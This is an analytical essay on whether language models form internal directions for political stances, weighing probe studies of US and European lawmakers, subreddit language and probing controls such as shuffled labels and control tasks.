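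To learn whether training on a community's posts leaves a trace of that community in a model, researchers need to train otherwise similar models with and without those posts and run both on the same test texts, because measuring text isn't enough. They have begun to try this with posts from the message board 4chan.

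## The case that mainstream divisions leave clearer directions

Training adjusts a language model to predict text, so a distinction that improves millions of predictions should shape the model more than one that improves a few thousand. The division between left and right appears in news reports, speeches, comment sections and encyclopedia articles, while a small forum's disputes mostly stay on the forum. If more frequent distinctions form clearer directions, left and right should be easier to separate inside the model than the opposing sides of any dispute within a close-knit community.

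The difference in volume is large. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled documents from the pre-training data of three open model families, which is the text a model learns to predict during the long first stage of training. Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% were left- or right-leaning. The samples excluded collections of code and mathematics, so the share of such documents in all the training data is somewhat lower.

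At that share, a collection of a billion documents would contain 54 million that lean left or right. These would outnumber a forum's 200,000 posts by 270 to 1.

The premise that frequency makes directions cleaner needs defending. The best evidence for it concerns facts, such as which city is the capital of which country.

### Frequent facts form linear relations

A fact can be split into a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". When a model completes the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", its computation passes through many layers and is far from linear. For some relations, though, a linear formula can stand in for most of that computation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked which relations these are. The formula is

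o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and o is the activation at the last layer, from which the model produces its answer. W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Each relation has only one W and one b, so the same formula has to map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

Merullo and colleagues fitted the formula to eight examples of each relation. For each example, they calculated how much every number in o would change if they nudged each number in s. They averaged the eight resulting tables to get W, and averaged o − Ws across the examples to get b.

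They then tested the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the formula gives the same answer as the full model. Causality is how often an edit works when the researchers run the formula backwards, for example to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training often gives the same answer to every question, which a formula can match without capturing anything. Causality is also more demanding than a probe's score, since it shows that the model's later computation depends on the edited activation.

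Next, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text. They searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms, which took 900 processors about a day. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models in the order it was used, along with copies of the models saved during training. They tested eight of these copies, the earliest saved after 41 billion tokens. They also tested GPT-J, an older open model, using counts from its whole dataset.

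Across 24 relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were weaker. Above a certain average count, relations were almost perfectly linear, with causality above 0.9:

| Model | Parameters | Average joint appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
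| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

It didn't matter when in training the model reached the threshold. A thousand appearances is one per 41 million tokens after the first 41 billion tokens, and one per 2 billion after two trillion. Relations above the threshold were linear at both points, so the absolute number of appearances seems to matter more than their share of the text.

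A model can learn rare facts without forming a linear relation for them. After a few worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together 21 times on average in the training data. If stances behave like facts, a model could likewise reproduce a small forum's views without having a clean direction that represents them.

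Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity. To show that, they would have had to retrain models with altered counts, which was too expensive. Lee and colleagues list two open problems: whether the relationship is causal and whether other factors matter.

### A stance is harder to count than a fact

Merullo and colleagues' main result covers only factual relations, so extending it to stance is an inference. This is difficult because no pair of words stands for a stance the way "France" and "Paris" stand for a fact. Someone can oppose a carbon tax without using any particular pair of words. Merullo and colleagues say they left out social associations for a similar reason. Models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

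They also tried eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, and the correlation with frequency fell to 0.42. It is unclear whether frequency matters less outside factual relations or the counts are inaccurate. As they point out, a model can learn what a historian is from many passages that never contain the phrase "researching history". Counts for a stance would probably miss even more of the relevant passages.

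The two kinds of linear structure also differ in size. The formula for a relation uses a table of weights to turn each subject into the right object, while a stance direction is a single line with two ends. A stance direction might therefore need far fewer examples than a relation, but we can't work out how many from the thresholds above.

Other evidence for the importance of frequency has similar limits. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, across many languages, a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, but this again concerns facts rather than stances. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared the balance of opinion on eight policy issues in the training data with the balance in the models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.88. That result concerns which side a model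 takes, not how well it separates the two sides internally.

A politician's ideology is a useful intermediate case because it concerns opinions but is linked to a name, much as the trumpet is linked to Miles Davis.

### How votes become an ideology score

Kim and colleagues' probes predicted DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on a method that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published in 1985. The method uses roll-call votes, which record each member's yes or no, and reduces the hundreds held in a typical two-year Congress to a few scores per member (Voteview, 2009).

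The method places members who vote together close together on a line. Suppose Ann votes for one bill while Bob and Cat vote against it. On a second bill, Ann and Bob vote in favour and Cat votes against. If each vote splits the line at a single point, Bob must be between Ann and Cat, since any other order would put someone on the wrong side of a split. Real voting is less consistent, so the method estimates the positions that best account for all the votes, allowing for some that don't fit. DW-NOMINATE also allows members' positions to change gradually over their careers, which puts different Congresses on the same scale.

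The method uses no definition of liberal or conservative. Researchers label the line liberal-conservative after seeing where members fall on it. In recent Congresses, one line accounts for most votes. According to Voteview, a second line was needed in the middle of the twentieth century to account for votes on civil rights, which divided members differently.

The scores reflect more than belief. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* cites research showing that parties influence their members' positions, and uses the more neutral term "ideal point". A senator who privately disagrees with the party but votes with it will look like a loyal partisan.

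### Reading ideology from a lawmaker's name

Kim and colleagues' study used 552 names, covering everyone associated with the 2019–2021 Congress, including President Trump and members who served only part of the term. Each prompt described the named person as "a politician in the United States" and began the answer with "In 2019", the name again and "said that". Only the name changed between prompts. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of this opening, before the model had written any of the statement.

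Each attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat outputs 128 numbers. Kim and colleagues fitted each head's probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(score − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

where x is the head's output for one lawmaker and the sum runs over the lawmakers in the fitting half. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting quirks of the lawmakers it happens to have. With the penalty switched off (λ = 0), the best rank correlation on the other half was 0.818. At λ = 1, it reached 0.854.

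The other two models gave similar results:

| Model | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe | Transfer to news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes were small neural networks, which can detect curved patterns that linear probes miss. They did slightly better than the linear probes on one model, slightly worse on another and about the same on the third, so a linear probe seems to capture nearly all of what can be read from a single head. Many of the best heads were in the middle layers.

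Choosing the best of 1,024 heads inflates the result a little, because some head will always score well by chance, but the same selection gave only about 0.15 in the earlier test with shuffled scores.

A more serious worry is that the models may have memorised lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores, which are on the web. The transfer to news outlets addresses this because outlets don't vote in Congress and so have no such scores. Kim and colleagues took the outlets' slant from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts rate articles in politically balanced groups, and put the outlets' names into a similar prompt. The probes fitted to lawmakers still ranked the outlets well, so they must have picked up something that lawmakers and outlets have in common.

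That common element could be a fairly crude association with one party or the other. Suppose a Congress has two parties of equal size whose scores don't overlap, which is roughly true of recent ones. A predictor that placed every Republican to the right of every Democrat, but ordered the members of each party at random, would be expected to reach a rank correlation of 0.75. If it also ordered the members within each party with a correlation of r, the total would be

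0.75 + 0.25r

For the total to be 0.854, r must be about 0.42. The best head therefore probably distinguishes moderate Republicans from hardliners to some extent, but party alone could account for most of the 0.854. The result is good evidence that a very mainstream division is easy to read, but weaker evidence that models place people finely along an ideological scale.

### The European Parliament is harder to read

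Kim and colleagues' results show that a mainstream division can leave a clear direction in a model. To show that the direction is clear *because* the division is mainstream, we need to compare it with a division that models encounter less often. Nourji (2026) makes this comparison in a Brown University student thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, by repeating the experiment on the European Parliament.

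Members of the European Parliament belong to national parties, which sit together in cross-national groups. Nourji used the 695 members who served between 1999 and 2004, when the European Union had 15 member states. Their scores come from the political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, who applied the NOMINATE method to the parliament's roll-call votes. Nourji changed only the institution and the year in the prompt used for Congress, and fitted new probes to the European scores.

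The table shows the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

| Politicians | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, 1999–2001 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| US Congress, 2001–2003 | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| US Congress, 2003–2005 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

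Correlations were far lower for the European Parliament in every model. Its probes also generalised less well to new lawmakers. The best head's correlation was 0.08 to 0.17 lower on them than on the lawmakers used for fitting, compared with a drop of only 0.01 to 0.02 for the recent Congress.

Nourji concludes that distance in time isn't the main cause of the European politicians' lower scores, and this seems right. Most of these politicians had left office long before anyone trained these models, but American lawmakers from the same years score almost as well as recent ones. Some of those Americans, such as Nancy Pelosi and Mitch McConnell, stayed prominent for another two decades, which surely helps, but most did not.

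Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology, and the American and European rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Heads that were good for one were usually good for the other, so the weak European result doesn't mean that the models handle European politics in an entirely different way. The heads may still use different directions for the two, since a probe could find different weights in the same head. Applying the American probes directly to the European members would have tested this.

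### What a name reveals by itself

Nourji also ran a control that changes how we should read both studies. It kept the names of the lawmakers in the 2019–2021 Congress and their real scores, but replaced the political prompt with an instruction to spell each name backwards. The best heads still reached 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen.

So a large part of what the probes detect comes from the politician's name. When a model processes "Mitch McConnell", it appears to retrieve something about McConnell's politics even when that isn't relevant to the task. What the ideology probes detect is therefore more like the facts Merullo and colleagues studied than it first appears, with the politician as the subject and a political position as the object.

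In all three models, these scores are higher than the European ones. In Llama 2, for instance, a probe predicts an American lawmaker's ideology better when the model is about to spell the lawmaker's name backwards (0.771) than it predicts a European lawmaker's ideology when the model is about to write a political statement (0.415). This difference seems much more likely to come from how much the models have learned about the lawmakers than from the political setting.

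Some of the signal may come from the names alone. A first name often indicates gender, and most of the women in that Congress were Democrats. Nourji suggests using the names of people who aren't politicians as a further control, to measure how much of the signal remains when the person has no political reputation.

The political prompt's scores are 0.08 to 0.20 higher than the control's. Nourji attributes the extra structure to political framing, noting that the control's ranking of heads correlated only 0.48 to 0.62 with those from the political prompts. But the two prompts differ in other ways. The political prompt repeats the name just before the activations are recorded, while the control gives the name once, followed by a spelling puzzle. A non-political prompt with the same layout, perhaps asking for a statement about gardening, would be a fairer comparison.

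### Scarce text, multi-party politics or weak labels

The volume argument could explain the European gap, because the models' training text is mostly English and most members of the European Parliament appear in it much less often than members of Congress do. Nourji lists this as a possible explanation, along with a possible mismatch between the European and American left–right divisions and the fact that much of the writing about these politicians isn't in English. The European scores themselves may also be worse.

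Weak labels can't fully explain the lower correlations, because Nourji used the same labels for all three models. If noise makes up a share n of the variance in a set of scores, it multiplies the correlation a probe can reach by about √(1 − n). For noise alone to explain Llama 3.1's drop from 0.881 to 0.667, n would have to be about 0.43. The same noise would lower Llama 2's correlation from 0.854 to about 0.65, but it fell to 0.415.

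Votes are also probably not such a poor guide to European politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used European parties' votes to estimate where experts place them on a left–right scale and a separate scale for social values. The votes accounted for 81–97% of the variation in placements across the two scales. But a party's position is an average over many people, so a score for one member from one five-year term could be much noisier.

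Multi-party politics is more plausible as part of the explanation. *L(u)PIN* (2024) warns that a single left–right line may not suit every democracy, since it works in the United States partly because positions on different issues tend to go together there. In the European Parliament, a second line separates supporters of European integration from opponents. Opponents can be left-wing or right-wing, so a model that had mainly learned to detect opposition to integration would do badly on the left–right score.

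Two-party politics also makes the American task easier. By the calculation above, a model can get most of the way to 0.85 using only each lawmaker's party, which American news reports constantly give, often in brackets after the name. For a European member, the model needs information on the national party and on how that party compares with parties from 14 other countries.

Kim and colleagues have some evidence against blaming the number of parties. They applied their American probes to 411 parties outside the United States, using left–right scores based on the parties' manifestos. The overall correlation was only 0.531, but it varied enormously:

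| Country | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.920 |
| Australia | 0.916 |
| Canada | 0.883 |
| United Kingdom | 0.845 |

In some other countries, the correlation was weak or negative. New Zealand and Canada both have several parties in parliament, so a multi-party system doesn't by itself prevent a probe from working. The four countries where the probe worked are all English-speaking, which fits the idea that scarce English text causes the poor correlations elsewhere.

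These country figures are less reliable than they look, though, because each is based on a handful of parties. The prompts also named the party, and some names make it easy to guess, even with little political knowledge, that one party is to the right of another, as with the Conservative Party and the Labour Party. An untranslated name gives an English-trained model fewer clues.

Scarcity therefore seems the most likely main cause, but no one has tested it directly, and the results from the three models don't fit it neatly. Llama 3.1 does much better than Llama 2 on the European Parliament, and Nourji suggests that broader multilingual training may be part of the reason. But Qwen 2.5 covers a similarly broad range of languages and does hardly better than Llama 2.

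A direct test would count how often each politician's name appears in a model's training data and check whether the probe makes larger errors for rarely mentioned politicians. The OLMo models would be suitable, since Merullo and colleagues have already built the counting tool. The test could stay within Congress, which has plenty of obscure members, and this would remove most of the trouble with languages, party systems and labels. If obscure representatives turned out to be as hard to place as European ones, that would be strong evidence for the volume argument.

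### A small forum may still have enough text

A small forum's text may be scarce overall but plentiful on the few subjects its members care about. So even if scarcity explains the European gap, the forum's views aren't necessarily harder to separate than national ones.

Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are absolute counts rather than shares of the training data. If the imaginary forum with 200,000 posts existed to argue about climate change, and 1% of its posts mentioned both carbon dioxide and the phrase "trace gas", the two would appear together 2,000 times. That is twice the threshold for OLMo-7B, about equal to the one for GPT-J and half the one for OLMo-1B. The 54 million political documents elsewhere in the collection don't reduce this count. By contrast, a member of the European Parliament could be mentioned in dozens of newspapers and still appear fewer than a thousand times in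 English.

A threshold also limits the advantage of being mainstream. Once a relation's causality reaches 0.9, more text can raise it only slightly, because the maximum is 1. If stance directions work the same way, national politics would have an edge only over communities that fall below the threshold. Above it, how well views separate would depend on other factors, including how distinctive the language is and how much the texts vary. Enormous volume could even be a disadvantage, since text about national politics comes from every kind of writer and so may vary more.

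Larger models may need less text. OLMo-7B's threshold is a quarter of OLMo-1B's, and the two have much the same training data. If thresholds kept falling as models grew, more small communities would meet them. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-J's threshold is twice OLMo-7B's although the models are nearly the same size.

The name-based experiments probably overstate how much a forum's obscurity matters. A model can place 695 European politicians only if it has learned something about each of them, but a probe on forum posts doesn't require the model to know who wrote them, because the post itself may contain the argument. A model that has never encountered the forum could still work out that a post calling carbon dioxide a harmless trace gas is against cutting emissions. Tam's probe on congressional tweets similarly relied on what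 politicians wrote rather than on facts the model had learned about their names. For text that states its position plainly, general skill at reading English may matter more than exposure to the community.

Concentrated text has limits. The thresholds apply to the average over all the pairs in a relation, so one popular slogan would not be enough for a relation to qualify. A direction for the forum's stance might also overlap heavily with a neighbouring one, such as general distrust of government, a problem called entanglement. And a close-knit forum where nearly everyone agrees may give a model thousands of examples of one stance but very few of its opposite in the same vocabulary. By contrast, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by less than three to one in the pre-training datasets described above, so models train on plenty of both.

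A more repetitive forum reaches any given number of examples more easily, but it may be repeating a phrase more than a view. Two thousand posts containing "trace gas" could give a model a very clean direction for people who use that phrase, which may not be a direction for their view.

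## The case that probes detect vocabulary and membership rather than stance

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to posts from r/climateskeptics and posts from the rest of Reddit, and the probe sorts new posts with 95% accuracy. The probe may have learned to recognise the forum rather than a stance on climate change. The forum's posts use its own slang and are about the climate, unlike most of Reddit. They may also be longer or contain more links, and a few prolific members may have written a large share of them.

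The sceptic argues that the probe would score about 95% whether or not models represent stance, so we can learn very little from the score. This also weakens the case for using close-knit communities, because the more distinctive a forum's language is, the more easily a probe can succeed without detecting anyone's views.

### How a probe can be 95% accurate and miss the stance

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts from a climate-sceptic forum and 1,000 posts about climate policy from elsewhere. Of the forum posts, 900 oppose climate policy and 100 support it, while the other set has 900 in support and 100 opposed. A probe that responds only to slang classifies 95% of the forum posts and 5% of the others as coming from the forum. The researcher then interprets "from the forum" as "against climate policy".

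| Posts | Number | Right about the forum | Right about the stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members against climate policy | 900 | 95% | 95% |
| Members in favour | 100 | 95% | 5% |
| Outsiders in favour | 900 | 95% | 95% |
| Outsiders against | 100 | 95% | 5% |
| All posts | 2,000 | 95% | 86% |

The stance probe's 86% accuracy comes entirely from the overlap between membership and stance. If the four groups counted equally, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

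Labelling every post by its stance and refitting the probe helps less than one might hope. Let stance and membership each be +1 or −1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Suppose the activations contain a noisy reading of each, where the noise has variance a for stance and b for membership. The weighted sum that best predicts stance then gives membership

ρa / (1 + b − ρ²)

times as much weight as it gives stance. In the example, ρ is 0.8. If membership is easy to read (b = 0.25, a d' of 4) and stance is hard to read (a = 4, a d' of 1), the ratio is about 5.2. With normally distributed noise, this probe gets the stance right for 88% of all posts but only 10% of posts by dissenting members and outsiders who agree with the forum. The researcher gave it correct stance labels, and it still relies mainly on slang.

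The ratio drops to zero if ρ is zero, which requires the researcher to collect all four kinds of post in equal numbers. This is hardest in a close-knit forum, where dissenters are rare. Studies of politicians have a similar problem, since Nourji's control showed that much of the signal comes with a lawmaker's name, regardless of the task.

### Telling members from onlookers

A probe trained to distinguish a climate forum from all of Reddit can succeed by detecting the topic. Comparing the forum with outsiders who discuss the same topic makes more sense. Minot, Trujillo and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison for seven pairs of subreddits in *Distinguishing In-Groups and Onlookers by Language Use*. For instance, r/NoNewNormal opposed pandemic restrictions, and r/CovIdiots existed to mock people who opposed them. For each pair, they collected a year of comments, combined each user's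 comments into one text, and trained classifiers to predict which forum the user came from.

One of these classifiers used only weighted word counts, and the other was Longformer, a small transformer built for long texts. Neither was a probe on a large language model. The table shows Longformer's AUC and both classifiers' Matthews correlation (the correlation between predicted and actual labels).

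| Community | Onlookers | AUC, Longformer | Correlation, word counts | Correlation, Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/LatterDaySaints | r/ExMormon | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/BigMouth | r/BanBigMouth | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/TheRedPill | r/TheBluePill | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| r/vegan | r/antivegan | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| r/ProtectAndServe | r/Bad_Cop_No_Donut | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| r/NoNewNormal | r/CovIdiots | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
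| r/SuperStraight | r/SuperStraightPhobic | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Words less obvious than the topic terms account for nearly all of these scores. "Doomer", "narrative" and "sheep" pointed to r/NoNewNormal, while "idiots", "covidiot" and "crocs" pointed to r/CovIdiots. The topic terms can't explain the scores because they were common in both subreddits. "Mask" was the 24th most common word in r/NoNewNormal and the 28th in r/CovIdiots, and "vaccine" was 55th and 37th. When Minot and colleagues kept only users with at least ten comments and 100 words, the word-count classifier almost caught up with Longformer on this pair, scoring 0.57 against 0.60. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell most members from onlookers, even when both groups discuss the same topic.

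We can't tell from the study whether the classifiers also detected stance, because its labels record only where people posted. Minot and colleagues call participation a noisy label for group identity. They also removed users whose comments had an average score below 1, to exclude people who had come to harass the other forum. This made sense for their purposes, but users also downvote dissenting members of their own forum, so the filter probably removed many of the people whose comments could have separated stance from membership.

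The word-count classifier did worse on the 520 r/NoNewNormal users with more than 400 comments, who seemed to have longer and more general conversations. This favours the sceptic, because these users were surely among the forum's most committed members, yet their wording didn't reflect that commitment.

### What remains after translating the jargon

Translating one forum's jargon into another's could separate differences in dialect from more interesting ones. Milbauer, Mathew and Evans (2021), in *Aligning Multidimensional Worldviews and Discovering Ideological Differences*, tried this with over a billion comments from 32 large subreddits.

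Milbauer and colleagues trained a separate Word2Vec model on each community. The vectors aren't directly comparable, because each training run arranges its space differently. They therefore took 5,000 very common words as anchors and found the linear transformations that best lined the anchors up. Applying these to any other word from one community gives a point in the other community's space, and the word nearest to that point is the translation. About 70% of words translated to themselves in 2016 and 65% in 2019. They call the rest misaligned.

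r/politics, which leans liberal, and r/the_donald, which supported Donald Trump, discussed much the same topics. Yet "democrat" in r/politics translated to "republican" in r/the_donald, and "socialized medicine" to "universal healthcare". In the other direction, "foxnews" translated to "cnn". Nobody had told the method which words were political.

Differences in topic and slang alone don't easily explain this, but misaligned words don't necessarily indicate disagreement. Milbauer and colleagues also found that "husband" in r/askwomen translates to "wife" in r/askmen, and that "riot", the company behind the video game League of Legends, translates to "valve", the company behind its rival Dota 2. In both pairs, each word plays the same role in its own community's conversations. "Democrat" and "republican" may likewise be each forum's word for its own side, in which case the misalignment would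 reveal membership but not views on policy. Rare words can also misalign because the model has too few examples to learn good vectors for them.

Yitzchak (2026), in *When Words Divide*, compared word use in Democratic and Republican subreddits over about fifteen years and found that the two groups had drifted further apart in how they used most politically characteristic words. The comparison assumes that people who post in a party's subreddit mostly share its politics, and Yitzchak acknowledges that this introduces some noise.

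### Extreme writing has a style of its own

A probe might also detect how extreme a text is rather than which side it takes. Durrheim and colleagues' anti-vaccine tweets, for instance, were close to angry language in general. An older study of news tested more directly whether extreme writing differs from the mainstream more than left differs from right.

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,627 articles that nine publishers released over seven weekdays shortly before the 2016 US election. Three of the publishers were mainstream, three were extremely partisan on the left and three on the right. The study compared their styles using Unmasking, a method that trains a classifier to separate two sets of texts, removes the features that helped most, and repeats. If accuracy falls quickly, only a few features separated the sets,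 so their styles are similar. Accuracy fell faster for left against right than for either against the mainstream, so by this measure the two extremes are closer in style to each other than to the mainstream.

Potthast and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell partisan from mainstream articles, leaving one partisan side out of the training data. The last column of the table is the average of the two before it.

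| Side left out | Features | Accuracy on that side | Accuracy on mainstream | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Style | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Left | Topic words | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Right | Style | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Right | Topic words | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The paper stresses accuracy on the missing side, where style beats topic both times. When the mainstream articles are included, style no longer beats topic for the left and beats it only slightly for the right. Still, an average of 0.70 is well above guessing, and the test articles came from publishers absent from the training set, so the classifiers weren't just recognising house style.

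Some of this shared style may be page layout. Mainstream articles averaged 20 paragraphs and 692 words, while partisan articles on both sides averaged about 14 paragraphs and 400 words, and the classifiers could use paragraph count as a feature.

A probe fitted to separate an angry fringe forum from ordinary news could easily learn a direction for stridency rather than stance. A simple test is to run the probe on posts by the forum's angriest opponents. If it classifies those posts as the forum's too, it isn't detecting the forum's stance.

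### A single political axis mixes several concepts

Even a probe fitted to stance labels can mix up different views if the labels are too broad. "Left" and "right" bundle opinions that don't always go together. France's National Front, which many people call far right, has supported left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore split the axis into four:

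| Dimension | Left-leaning pole | Right-leaning pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write statements from opposing viewpoints about each of 970 news headlines, then looked for a direction for each viewpoint in eight open models. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a cosine similarity of 0.85, meaning they pointed in much the same direction. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models separate the concepts only in later layers.

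The 0.85 may have a nonpolitical explanation. The method behind it finds the direction along which pairs of statements differ most, whether or not that difference is political. Left- and right-leaning statements almost overlapped in early layers, so the strongest difference at layer 8 might be something like sentence length, which could be common to all four dimensions.

A probe for a single left–right axis did about as well as the separate probes on statements like those used for training. On statements from a political quiz and a media-bias rating exercise, its accuracy fell while the separate probes stayed accurate. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o and keywords such as "equality" and "market" to generate the training statements, so success on statements written by other people is more reassuring.

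This matters when comparing a forum with a national division. A forum devoted to one issue has one disagreement with outsiders, while left and right have at least four that partly conflict. People who are left-wing on taxes and right-wing on crime fall between the two clusters, which lowers the national probe's score. The forum's probe could score higher simply because its question is narrower. It would be fairer to compare the forum's and the national parties' stances on emissions.

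### Stance classifiers don't transfer reliably to new topics

A probe that detects a general representation of being for or against something should still work when the topic changes. Almost all the evidence on this comes from text classifiers rather than probes on activations, but classifiers can also learn one topic's vocabulary instead of stance.

*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with Arabic tweets. In one track, the training tweets were about COVID-19 vaccines and digital transformation, and the test tweets were about electric cars and a school reform called the Trimester System. The organisers trained seven small language models as baselines, which got F1 scores between 0.54 and 0.72. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A large general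 model, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.75 from instructions alone, and the winning team reached 0.94.

Some systems handle new topics very well, but oddly, they did better on unrelated topics than on a related one. In the other track, the training data also covered women's empowerment and the test was about women driving, but the best score was only 0.90. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that the school reform was easy because 70% of the tweets opposed it, often bluntly, so negative words were enough to identify the stance. Tweets about women driving contained more sarcasm and conditional support. Their data can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, a high transfer score may partly reflect an ability to recognise complaints.

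English results are worse. *TwiUSD* (2025) trained eight classifiers on people's stances towards Donald Trump and tested them on stances towards Joe Biden. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.48. A classifier that had learned to recognise Trump supporters would do particularly badly on this test, since it would mark them as in favour of Biden.

*MLSD* (2025) found that a few examples from the new topic improved six classifiers. The classifiers may have already learned something general that needed a small adjustment, or a few examples may be enough to pick up the new vocabulary.

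A probe's score can drop on a new topic because the topic is harder to classify, even if the probe transfers well. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested general-purpose models, without topic-specific training, on Reddit replies to misinformation. Anthropic's Sonnet scored 0.65 on environmental topics and 0.52 on health. The environmental discussions contained more terms tied to specific claims, which probably helped. So a probe trained on climate and tested on vaccines should be compared with a probe trained on vaccines, as well as with its own score on climate.

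### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers have a range of controls available, each aimed at a different shortcut:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels at random and refits | Success from having many dimensions and few texts |
| Control task | Gives each word or group its own arbitrary labels | Memorised words, authors or forums |
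| Masked jargon | Hides the forum's distinctive words | Reliance on a list of slang |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites posts in plain English | Reliance on slang, phrasing or format |
| Held-out authors | Tests on people absent from training | Reliance on personal habits |
| Held-out topics | Tests on subjects absent from training | Reliance on one topic's vocabulary |
| Matched text volume | Equalises the number and length of texts | An advantage from having more text |

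Shuffling the labels is the most common control and the least useful against the sceptic. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) treats a drop in probe performance under random labels as a sign that the probe had found a meaningful link between activations and labels. That inference is right, but the link could be based on slang. Random labels are unrelated to slang or stance, so a slang detector and a stance detector would both fail on them.

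**Control tasks** are a stricter test. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then fitted the same kinds of probe to a control task, in which every distinct word had a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words.

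Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone may therefore favor the one where vocabulary is easiest to read.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a version that suits forums better. Its probes predicted whether a model's internal state at some point in a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Since a state's position in the chain already gave a clue about correctness, one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The forum equivalent is to shuffle stance labels among the posts within each forum, for both training and testing. This keeps the link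 between forum and stance but breaks the link between each post and its own stance. In the imaginary example above, the slang detector would score 86% on both the shuffled and the real labels, so its selectivity would be zero. By contrast, the reasoning probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

However, control tasks assume that activations can't contain the answers to an arbitrary task, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption because activations do contain the identity of words, which a probe can use to look up arbitrary labels. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found across 25 models that linear probes could identify a word's base form very accurately in early layers, yet selectivity stayed near zero. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe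 could have relied on vocabulary.

**A classifier fitted to the text alone** is useful alongside all of these. The one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses only short sequences of characters, not a language model's activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes identified with 90% accuracy which of six levels of thinking a question called for. A classifier based on word counts reached 73%, and guessing would give 17%. Comparing the probe only with guessing would make it look far more impressive than it is. Even the 17-point gap between the probe and the word-count classifier may involve vocabulary, since word counts treat synonyms as unrelated and ignore word order.

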